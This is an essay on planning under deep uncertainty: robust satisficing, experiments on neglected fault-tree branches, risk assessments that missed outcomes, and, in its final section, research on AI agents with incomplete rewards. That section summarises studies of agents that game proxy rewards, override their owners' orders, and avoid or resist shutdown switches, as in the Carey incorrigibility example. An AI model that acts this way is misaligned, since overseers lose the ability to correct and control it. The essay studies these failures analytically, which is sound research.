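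### Whether counting futures brings back probabilities

Robust satisficing is the rule that planners should choose the option that gives satisfactory results across the widest range of possibilities. Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish two versions. Planners can look for satisfactory results across possible futures or, if they have a representor, for satisfactory expected values across its probability functions.

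Either version has an advantage over choosing the plan that is best on a single best guess, since that plan might be disastrous under other guesses that fit the evidence equally well. Either version also avoids a common complaint about the maximality rule, that it lets one unusual probability function decide whether an option is permissible. Mogensen and Thorstad find the idea appealing, but they see a problem with the word "widest". To say that a plan is satisfactory on more of the functions, planners must give the functions weights, and these weights look very much like probabilities.

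If the weights on the probability functions are themselves probabilities, the planners end up with the single number they said they couldn't provide. Suppose they give equal weight to two functions, one with a 20 per cent chance of drought and one with a 60 per cent chance. Averaging gives a 40 per cent chance, which they could have used from the start. Savage raised this objection to probabilities of probabilities long before anyone applied it to planning.

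Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer, which is that weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the functions is correct and the planners don't know which. On a common philosophical view, no single function is correct, because the evidence is incomplete and the whole set is the right response to it. The weights would then measure how much of the set favours a plan, not how likely any function is to be correct. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that everyone will be persuaded. Writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that they think one function is correct.

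Planners who count futures can't give this answer, because exactly one future will happen. Counting the futures in which a plan is satisfactory gives the same ranking as assigning every future the same probability and choosing the plan most likely to be good enough. Splitting a state in two can therefore change the ranking, a familiar weakness of equal probabilities. Suppose reservoir A is satisfactory in six wet futures and reservoir B in four dry ones. If the analysts split each dry future into one with high demand and one with low demand, and B is satisfactory in both, B leads by eight futures to six.

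Planners can avoid this by not counting futures. Lempert and colleagues say that Robust Decision Making doesn't determine the best strategy and only reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs. The water agency could learn that A fails in dry futures and B in wet ones, and then debate how seriously to take the risk of drought. This use of the simulations is easier to defend than a score out of ten. But people must still decide which futures deserve attention before they make the final choice, and they may still judge that by probability.

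### Satisfactory compared with what

Planners also have to decide what counts as satisfactory. In Robust Decision Making, they usually measure this by regret, so a strategy is satisfactory in a future if it does nearly as well there as the best strategy on the list. Adding an omitted strategy to the list can then change the choice between the others, as it can under minimax regret. In the following example, a result is satisfactory if its regret is 2 or less.

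| Strategy | Results in four futures | Satisfactory without C | Satisfactory with C | Results of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 10, 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 7, 7, 5, 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 9, 9, 0, 0 | | 2 | 2 |

Option A is satisfactory in the most futures until the planners add option C, which makes option B satisfactory in the most. If they instead require a fixed result of at least 6, A is satisfactory in the most futures whether or not they have thought of C.

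Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed threshold for this reason. They compare it with approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Under ordinary voting, a climate policy that combines a tax and a subsidy might beat a tax alone by 60 per cent to 40. If someone divides the combined policy into two versions with different subsidies, its supporters may split 30 to 30, and the tax will win. Approval voting avoids this if people's standards stay the same, because supporters of the combined policy can vote for both versions. This matters for planning because analysts can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

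Lempert, Popper and Bankes prefer to judge strategies by regret because decision-makers want to avoid ones that will look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give this reason less weight, especially when the aim is to avoid catastrophe. If the planet became uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have a regret of zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. They also concede that another voting rule might be better than approval voting, in which case the comparison with voting would no longer support any kind of threshold.

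A fixed threshold protects planners against omitted strategies but not against omitted futures. If the table leaves out two futures in which B is satisfactory and A isn't, B is actually satisfactory in five futures and A in four. The threshold also doesn't show how badly a strategy fails. In the third future, B's result of 5 just misses the standard, but C's result of 0 might mean that the city floods.

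### A defence for institutions

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad leave open whether robust satisficing tells people which choice is right or is only a practical way of choosing. If it is only a practical method, there should be evidence that it works, and they think there is very little for decisions about the distant future. The studies they mention look at how people use the planning tools and what users think of them. Nobody has yet been able to compare the long-run results of plans made with and without the tools.

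In a paper on institutions, Thorstad argues for the practical interpretation. Companies often rely on rules of thumb that suit only one kind of decision. For example, Cisco, a maker of computer networking equipment, had a rule that any company it bought should have no more than 75 employees, at least three quarters of them engineers. Planning methods for deep uncertainty are simplified procedures too, but a government or company can use them for a wide range of problems. They take too much effort for someone choosing apples in a shop, but an agency building a flood barrier has the staff and computers to use them, a group of people to consult and enough at stake to justify the effort.

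Thorstad uses the distinction, already drawn for individuals, between the best option and a sensible way of choosing to explain why planners don't just maximise expected value. A full probability model of the Thames in 2100 would be enormously expensive, and many reputable consultants would refuse to build one because they couldn't make it reliable. A simpler method may also lead to better choices if the complex model fits its sparse data too closely.

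Thorstad gives a similar answer to Sniedovich's charge that info-gap analysis is just maximin under another name. The final rule may well be old, but there is new advice on everything that comes before it, including how to build the model, which futures to look at, how to find more options and when to stop.

This is a good defence of the procedure, but it gives less support to any particular rule for making the final choice. An agency can check within a few years whether its consultations uncovered problems that its first model had missed, but not whether robust satisficing led to the best flood defences for the next century. Thorstad's argument that full probability models are expensive and unreliable is a reason to look for alternatives, but it doesn't show that the available ones work well.

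The consultations may also be the best protection these methods offer against omitted outcomes, because a drainage engineer or a local resident may know about something that isn't in the program. They are less likely to help if everyone consulted has the same training. Thorstad notes that institutions are prone to groupthink, particularly when their members are very similar.

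## Studies of people and of risk assessments that missed the deciding outcome

Consulting a drainage engineer helps only if the engineer notices that something is missing from the model. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people notice such gaps, using a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

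The diagram was a fault tree, which engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report that 93 college students saw the full tree, with six named causes and a catch-all, "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six named causes removed. The researchers warned in the instructions that the named causes probably didn't cover everything. Each student divided 100 delayed trips among the causes shown. The researchers repeated part of the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

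If people had allowed for the missing branches, they would have increased their catch-all by the whole share that others gave to those branches on the full tree.

| Cause | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39% | Not shown | 38% | Not shown |
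| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |
| Correct share for "all other problems" | | 47% | | 44% |

The share students assigned to the catch-all rose from 8 to 14 per cent when it should have risen to 47. Most of the shortfall went to the causes still shown on the tree. On the other pruned tree, which lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, the catch-all received 23 per cent instead of 61.

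Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to the catch-all, while the students who saw the same pruned tree moved only 16 per cent. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other. But a later experiment, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

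An error of this size can easily change a decision. Suppose a driver can buy jump leads, which help only with a flat battery, or pay three times as much for breakdown cover that deals with every failure. The leads are better value if the battery causes more than a third of failures. The driver would buy the cover based on the estimates of students who saw the full tree, but the leads based on the estimates of those who saw the pruned tree. In a second study by the same researchers, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

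People may have reasons other than forgetfulness for leaving the catch-all too small. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations, called availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that causes don't come to mind unless the tree names them. Ambiguity means that people stretch a named cause to cover others, so that a loose ignition wire counts as a battery problem. Credibility means that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. That trust is reasonable, since people who draw diagrams usually do include them, but it's dangerous when one has been overlooked.

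The researchers could score the answers only because they knew what they had removed. The experiment therefore measures how much people neglect causes that someone else has already listed, such as ignition trouble, which most students had surely heard of. Nobody can draw the full tree when some causes are unknown to everyone, so there is no correct share to compare an answer with.

### A new prize in the urn

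Other experiments test how people respond when they discover a new possibility. Under reverse Bayesianism, the discovery should leave the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) tested this on 344 people in Germany, in a working paper also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*.

Participants watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. Without knowing the mixture, they estimated the chance of drawing each prize. The experimenters then showed them that a second urn contained a new prize, worth either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied its 15 balls into the first. The true probabilities of the old prizes fell from 40 and 60 per cent to 32 and 48, but their ratio stayed at two to three.

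On average, people kept to the rule. The mean ratio changed by less than 0.04 in every version of the experiment. But of the 343 people in the ratio analysis, only 68 kept the same ratio, while 153 raised it and 122 lowered it, mostly by a little.

This was an easy test for the rule, because everyone could see the old balls were still there in the same numbers. The man in Steele and Stefánsson's surprise-party example had no such assurance. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), the published version of the research, deals with a case closer to his, in which the old regime might have been replaced by a new one. Participants eventually dropped their old model for a completely different one. People seem able to tell, at least in a laboratory, whether a discovery adds to what they knew or undermines it.

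Participants were not as good at expecting a discovery. Before the second urn appeared, they left no probability, on average, for a prize they hadn't seen. That was reasonable for those whose instructions promised exactly two prizes. But the others also left none on average, even though they knew that the experimenters might add new kinds of ball at any time.

In a second experiment, participants drew coloured marbles from a digital urn and had to state a probability for "any other possible color". They lowered this probability as they drew more marbles and as they saw more unexpected colours, but about a third still expected another colour after the last draw. Asking people directly about the unknown may help, though the two experiments differ in several ways. The fault-tree study suggests limited gains, because its participants had a line for other problems in front of them and still gave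 it far too little weight.

### Whether surprises make people cautious

If an unforeseen event made people more careful in general, that would partly make up for their failure to expect it. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion*, found signs of this in an experiment in which more than 500 participants made 32 choices between a lottery and a sure payment. In the first 16 choices, some participants didn't know all the prizes or their probabilities. In the later choices everyone had full information, but these participants still chose risky lotteries less often than the others did. Pleasant surprises had the same effect as unpleasant ones.

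Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, expected to find that discovering unforeseen outcomes changes people's willingness to take risks, but their experiment with 437 participants did not show this. Each person chose between a fully described lottery and various sure payments, then did the same with a different lottery, then returned to the first. For one group, the screen at first showed only three of the second lottery's prizes, $14, $20 and $25. It hid prizes of $0 and $8, which together had a 32 per cent chance. Based on the prizes shown, the lottery would have paid about $17.30 on average, more than any sure payment on offer, but its true average was $13. When a hidden prize came up, a message in red told participants about it. Back at the first lottery, this group was about as willing to gamble as people who had seen all the prizes from the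 start.

Ma and Schipper suggest that the earlier result may come from the study's design. Its first lotteries had seven prizes and its later ones only two, so participants who had already faced hidden prizes may have suspected that some were still hidden. In that case, their choices reflected a sensible distrust of the list, which they had once found incomplete, rather than greater aversion to risk.

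Ma and Schipper admit that their null result is weak evidence too. They tested a single lottery with no losses, and around 40 per cent of participants made inconsistent choices in the final phase. Finding out that a lottery can pay nothing is also a much milder experience than living through a war or a banking crisis, which some field studies have linked to lasting caution. Surprise can also make people less cautious. In the urn experiment, people who knew that new prizes might appear valued the gamble more highly than people who didn't, apparently because they hoped for good ones. An organisation shouldn't count on its staff becoming suitably cautious after a surprise.

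### Options that nobody wants

An added option can change people's choices even if it is plainly worse than one they already have. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) demonstrated this in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, which reports experiments on choices between products. Suppose someone is choosing between a large flat 40 minutes from work and a small one 10 minutes away, and an agent offers a third that is slightly smaller than the large one and 50 minutes away. The large flat beats the third on both size and distance, but the small flat beats it only on distance. In the experiments, adding this kind of option, called a decoy, tended to increase the share of people who chose the option that beat it outright.

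Someone who switches from the small flat to the large one for this reason violates property alpha. Minimax regret can't justify the switch, because the decoy isn't the best flat in any respect. The customer who ordered steak after hearing about the frog's legs had learned something about the kitchen, but the flat-hunter learns little from the decoy unless the agent's selection of flats indicates what is normal in the area.

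The effect is less general than it once seemed. Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that it appeared mainly when they described the options with numbers, and that it usually failed when people saw pictures or tried the products. Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that nobody should expect it when people already have firm preferences or don't notice that one option beats another. Both points make sense if the decoy works by giving people an easy comparison when they have no better way to choose. The effect is therefore a risk with decision tables, which describe options with numbers and which people often draw up because they have no firm preference. Planners can guard against it by comparing the leading options again without the inferior ones.

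### Assessments that missed a connection

Professionals with more time and more at stake make similar mistakes. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges did. If the engineers' confidence was justified and their errors were independent, all seven would miss once in 128 times. But they were all judging the same embankment, so a single misunderstanding of the clay could explain every miss, and asking a second expert doesn't help much if both share the same misunderstanding.

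Some risk assessors understood the parts of a system but missed a connection between them. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss rose.

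On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a nuclear device, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that the designers understood the relevant physics but had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. That reaction supplied most of the explosion's energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers made this omission even though they were among the best physicists in the world and knew the stakes.

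These cases show what such failures look like but not how often they happen, because people collect them by looking for disasters and don't list the predictions that proved correct. Counting every attempt is more informative. According to Slovic and colleagues, about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled. This figure includes failures from causes that no engineer had considered, so it allows for omissions without anyone having to identify them. Yet in 1980 engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for a new dam.

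### When the calculation may be wrong

No such count exists for an event that has never happened, so assessors have to calculate its probability from theory. Ord and colleagues argue that a very small result should never be taken at face value. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

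P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This has the same form as the weighted average of values inside and outside a model, with the chance of a flawed argument as q. In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks solid and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. The first two rows below give the report's figure and this example, and the other two vary the example.

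| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it might turn a 10 per cent chance into 10.001 per cent. It usually raises a tiny estimate, since almost any other figure would be higher. By the same reasoning, an estimate very close to certainty should usually come down.

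The argument depends on how often careful work contains a serious error, and Ord and colleagues begin their estimate with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Arithmetic errors are more common. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that staff get the dose wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, although a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

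None of these figures measures the reliability of a safety report. They may overstate its error rate, because physicists have more time to check their sums than a nurse on a ward, and a rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion. They may also understate it, because journals don't retract every paper that is seriously wrong. The figures make an error rate of one in a billion hard to believe, which is enough for the argument, but they don't help anyone choose between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand.

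People's feeling of certainty is no better as a guide. In a study by Slovic and colleagues, participants picked the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90 per cent of the time.

### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State would produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more strange matter. A 1999 report estimated the chance at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation, partly because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe without visible harm. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the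 chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the reported risk.

The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The episode supports both halves of the formula, that experts can overlook a serious gap in an important safety argument and that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

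Ord and colleagues apply the method to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, supposing that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so the chance of disaster has to stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the collider is acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15 per cent. The method is hard to apply here because, as they admit, nobody has much idea what that chance is. They conclude that the safety report needed more work before it could settle the question.

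That chance is another catch-all, and it is as hard to estimate as the ones DiGiovanni discusses. A physicist who thinks it is one in a billion will find the collider safe, and the formula can't show that this is wrong. It does show that the disagreement is about this chance, and that a more precise main calculation won't resolve it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had worked on the safety case, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Even if both unknown chances were as low as one in a billion, their product would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is more than 10²² times Mangano's figure, so the calculated number would have almost no effect on the answer.

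One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since no argument proves beyond doubt that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel. Greaves makes much the same argument about helping an old lady across the road. The reply works for pencils, but it depends on someone being able to tell which dangers have a plausible mechanism, and the designers of Castle Bravo saw no mechanism for its 15-megaton explosion.

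Another objection is that Ord and colleagues may be wrong themselves. They accept this, but calculate that even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

Independent arguments are the best way to reduce the risk of error. The main safety study for the Large Hadron Collider used three in sequence. Any tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, so the ones that cosmic rays create would stop inside the Earth, which has survived them. If they were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, all three would fail together only once in a million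 times. But if all three depend on an assumption that has a one in a thousand chance of being false, adding more arguments that depend on it can't bring the risk of error below one in a thousand.

### Surprises in groundwater models

A groundwater model starts from a conceptual model, a description of the rocks, flows and processes that matter. Groundwater modelling is one of the few fields in which someone has tried to count how often this description turns out to be wrong. Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, defines a surprise as new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model, and estimates from limited evidence that surprises occur in 20 to 30 per cent of model analyses. This is far higher than any of the error rates for published papers, presumably because modellers cannot see underground and have to infer a whole region from a few boreholes.

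Bredehoeft sees no easy solution. He advises modellers to collect as much data as they can by several methods, and to accept that their understanding may change completely. Geologists have also long advised considering several hypotheses at once. But *A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research* notes that groundwater modellers rarely test even one hypothesis explicitly, and generally treat the conceptual model as a starting point.

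A planner could use Bredehoeft's figure as a first estimate of q, the probability that something outside the model happens, but it is probably too high for many decisions. A surprise in Bredehoeft's sense overturns the description of the aquifer, but the same well might still be the best place to pump from.

The figure could also understate or overstate how often models fail. Surprises come to light only if someone keeps collecting data, so models that nobody checked may contain errors that were never counted. But dramatic reversals are more likely to get written up than models that held, which would inflate the figure. For burying nuclear waste, the rate is at best a rough starting point. Groundwater is one of the main ways buried waste could reach the surface, and Bredehoeft warns that uncertainty about the conceptual model gets worse in long-term predictions. The surprises he counted emerged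 within a few decades of modelling, whereas a repository has to work for thousands of years.

A planner in a new field has even less evidence. Until someone checks the field's models against events, the field has no recorded surprises, however often its models omit outcomes. She can borrow a rate of omission from an older field, but she then has to judge how similar the two fields are, and she can't learn that from the experience of groundwater modellers.

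## AI agents whose objective or model omits something that matters

Designers often set an AI agent's objective by writing a reward function, a formula that scores the results of its actions. If they leave out something that matters, the agent gives it no weight when choosing. A human planner with an incomplete table may still hesitate when the recommended option looks wrong, but an agent that simply maximises its reward has no other standard for judging that option.

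### Rewards that leave out a valued feature

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world that compete for limited resources, and an agent whose reward covers only some of those features. Under certain conditions, an agent that keeps optimising any such reward eventually makes the person worse off, and there is no limit to how much worse.

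Suppose a warehouse owner values speed and safety but rewards the agent only for speed. The levels of speed and safety always add up to 4, and either one at level z is worth 16 × (1 − 2⁻ᶻ) to the owner, so each step up is worth half as much as the one before.

| Speed level | Safety level | Value of speed (the agent's reward) | Value of safety | Total value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
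| 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | −1 | 15.5 | −16 | −0.5 |
| 8 | −4 | 15.9 | −240 | −224.1 |

The agent's reward rises in every row. The owner gains at first, but after the second row she loses more in safety with each step than she gains in speed.

The theorem has two conditions. First, for any minimum value the person sets, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a state pushed too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns like the owner's ensure this. Second, an omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. If the law kept safety at level 1 or above, the agent would stop at speed 3 and the owner would have 22, more than she started with.

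Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the reward includes only two of these, no matter which two, optimising it for long enough leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

The model assumes that lowering one feature always frees resources for the others. In a real warehouse, injured staff can't work quickly, so an agent rewarded for speed would have some reason to protect them. An agent with limited power might also stop near the second row, where the omission has done no harm. The theorem describes what happens when optimisation goes on indefinitely, and doesn't establish how soon the losses begin.

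One remedy is to make the agent keep every omitted feature constant, so that any rise in its reward is a real gain. But someone then has to identify those features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the owner revise the reward as the agent works. At the start, one more level of speed adds 8 to the value she gets, while the lost safety reduces it by 1. Once speed and safety are both at level 2, another level of speed would add 2 and subtract 4, so she should change the reward. Revision is guaranteed to help only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast she can react. She also has to recognise which features matter most at each point. In the model she always can, since she left features out only because they were hard to specify, but an owner who had never thought of a hazard would leave it out of every revision.

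Fixing an omission can also create a new problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that is correct except for a small bonus at a stage that is useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 but is possible only once every 1,000 steps, while waiting at the earlier stage gives 5 per step. Pursuing the goal then averages about 0.1 per step, so the agent waits forever. Similarly, if the warehouse owner rewarded inspections to improve safety, the agent might do nothing but inspect.

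### Reading a reward as evidence

A designer who can't list everything that matters could have the agent treat the list as incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes doing this by having the agent read the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it.

In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass, but once in use it comes across lava, which her reward doesn't mention. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in. The alternative starts from the assumption that designers tend to choose rewards that work well where they test them:

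P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing)

β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each possible reward is to be the true one. Alice's test ground had no lava, so a reward that punished lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignored it. Her choice therefore gives the robot no evidence about the value of lava.

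A robot with this uncertainty can still cross the lava if it maximises expected value. Suppose the target is worth 20, each step costs 1, and the robot can take four steps across one square of lava or ten steps around it. If lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, the short route has an expected value of 16 and the detour 10, so the robot takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of the rewards it considered plausible. By that standard the short route is worth 6 and the detour 10, so the robot takes the detour.

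"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps had 5 per cent lava. The robot avoided lava reliably when its sensors had a separate signal for each terrain. It also did better than a robot that took its stated reward literally when it had no signal for lava and had to work from 50 raw measurements. The method did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for other terrain, so it could label lava as a target before the robot began to plan.

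The drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. When it plans for the worst case, its choice of route also depends on what it compares each route with, much as the choice under maximin can change when the same background prospect is added to every option. In a pilot comparison, measuring routes against typical behaviour in training worked best. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot recorded only the colour of each square, probably no reward in its set would represent what Alice wants.

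Follow-up work relaxed some of these requirements. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats each reward as further evidence. This made the designers' job easier and improved the results. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward to take any form for which the agent can calculate probabilities, although the stated reward is still a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. Neither change helps if something is missing from all the test environments and the agent's sensors can't detect it.

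### Deferring to an overseer

An agent that can't work out what its overseer wants might at least let her switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that uncertainty about her goals gives the agent a reason to do so, because her decision is evidence of what she wants. Suppose a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for her decision and she allows the plan only if it is good, the expected value is 6.

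This advantage disappears if the agent has never considered the harm she is worried about. An agent certain that the plan is worth 10 expects 10 whether it waits or not. If it also thinks she blocks good plans by mistake one time in ten, it expects only 9 from waiting, so it goes ahead.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that infer a person's preferences from her orders. With a correct model, the best such robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and it does better if the person makes mistakes. But suppose a kitchen robot's model includes price and taste and omits allergies. Because of an allergy, its owner orders a dish that is more expensive and blander than another. No sensible weighting of price and taste explains the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and cooks the other dish.

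In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models omitted relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but eventually did as well as possible. The researchers conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether it can find preferences that would make each order, taken by itself, the best choice. A robot with the right features can almost always find them. If this one often can't, it keeps obeying after the trial. With ten trial orders, a robot using this test did better than an ordinary learner when features were missing and just as well when none were. The test works only if the omission affects the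 trial orders. If the owner doesn't order anything because of her allergy during the trial, the robot passes and may override her later.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which a human's orders cannot correct a faulty agent. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the agent calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty agent is uncertain about θ, as the argument for deference recommends, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases the outcome is worth −50 to her, and her expected result is negative whatever orders she gives.

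Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. If the designers program the agent to shut down on command regardless of its calculations, the human can secure an expected value of at least 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the state in which the switch works if it can. Giving the agent a large reward for shutting down makes a sound agent shut down too. Carey also tries making the agent indifferent by giving it exactly the reward for shutting down that it would have received for continuing. Even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch then leads the agent to avoid it.

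Carey chose these numbers to make the problem visible. Without a switch, the human does best by ordering the risky action when θ is 0 and the safe one when it is 1. Her expected result is then positive if the chance of a sign error is below about 6 per cent. The example shows that an agent's uncertainty protects people only from errors its hypotheses allow for, not that value learning usually fails. Carey adds that an agent would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no computer could do the necessary calculations.

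Later results make the conditions for deference more exact. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a preference-learning agent will shut down when asked under certain conditions, one of which is that it has access to everything the human has observed. That condition fails when an overseer presses the shutdown button because she has noticed something the agent's sensors can't detect. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines a common model that treats people as noisy choosers. If the inferred reward must correctly rank the agent's possible ways of behaving, the model can be wrong about how noisy people are but not about anything else.

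*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that an agent that only maximises expected reward can have no reason to shut down. In the paper's set-up, shutting down yields zero reward forever, while some states that people consider catastrophic still yield slightly more than zero. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that keeping human correction is worthwhile for an agent that has good reason to be uncertain about its goal and correctly sees people as the source of that goal. An agent that regards its goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference has an incentive to avoid correction.

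### Actions the agent hasn't discovered

An agent with a perfect reward may still not know that its best action exists. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. In the extended model, the agent knows only some of the available actions but can choose to explore, which may reveal a new one.

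Whether the agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible depends on how likely each attempt is to discover a missing action. Let D(t) be the chance that attempt t discovers one, given that one is still missing and every earlier attempt has failed. If no attempt is certain to succeed and the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is finite, no method can guarantee near-optimal results. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm by Halpern and colleagues eventually achieves them.

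| Chance of discovery on attempt t | Sum | Still undiscovered after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | Finite | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50.05% |
| 1/(t + 1) | Infinite | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Always 1% | Infinite | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |

In the first row, the agent finds the missing action at most half the time, however long it searches, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward that action would give. Similarly, a mathematician may know that a proof would be valuable without being able to think of one.

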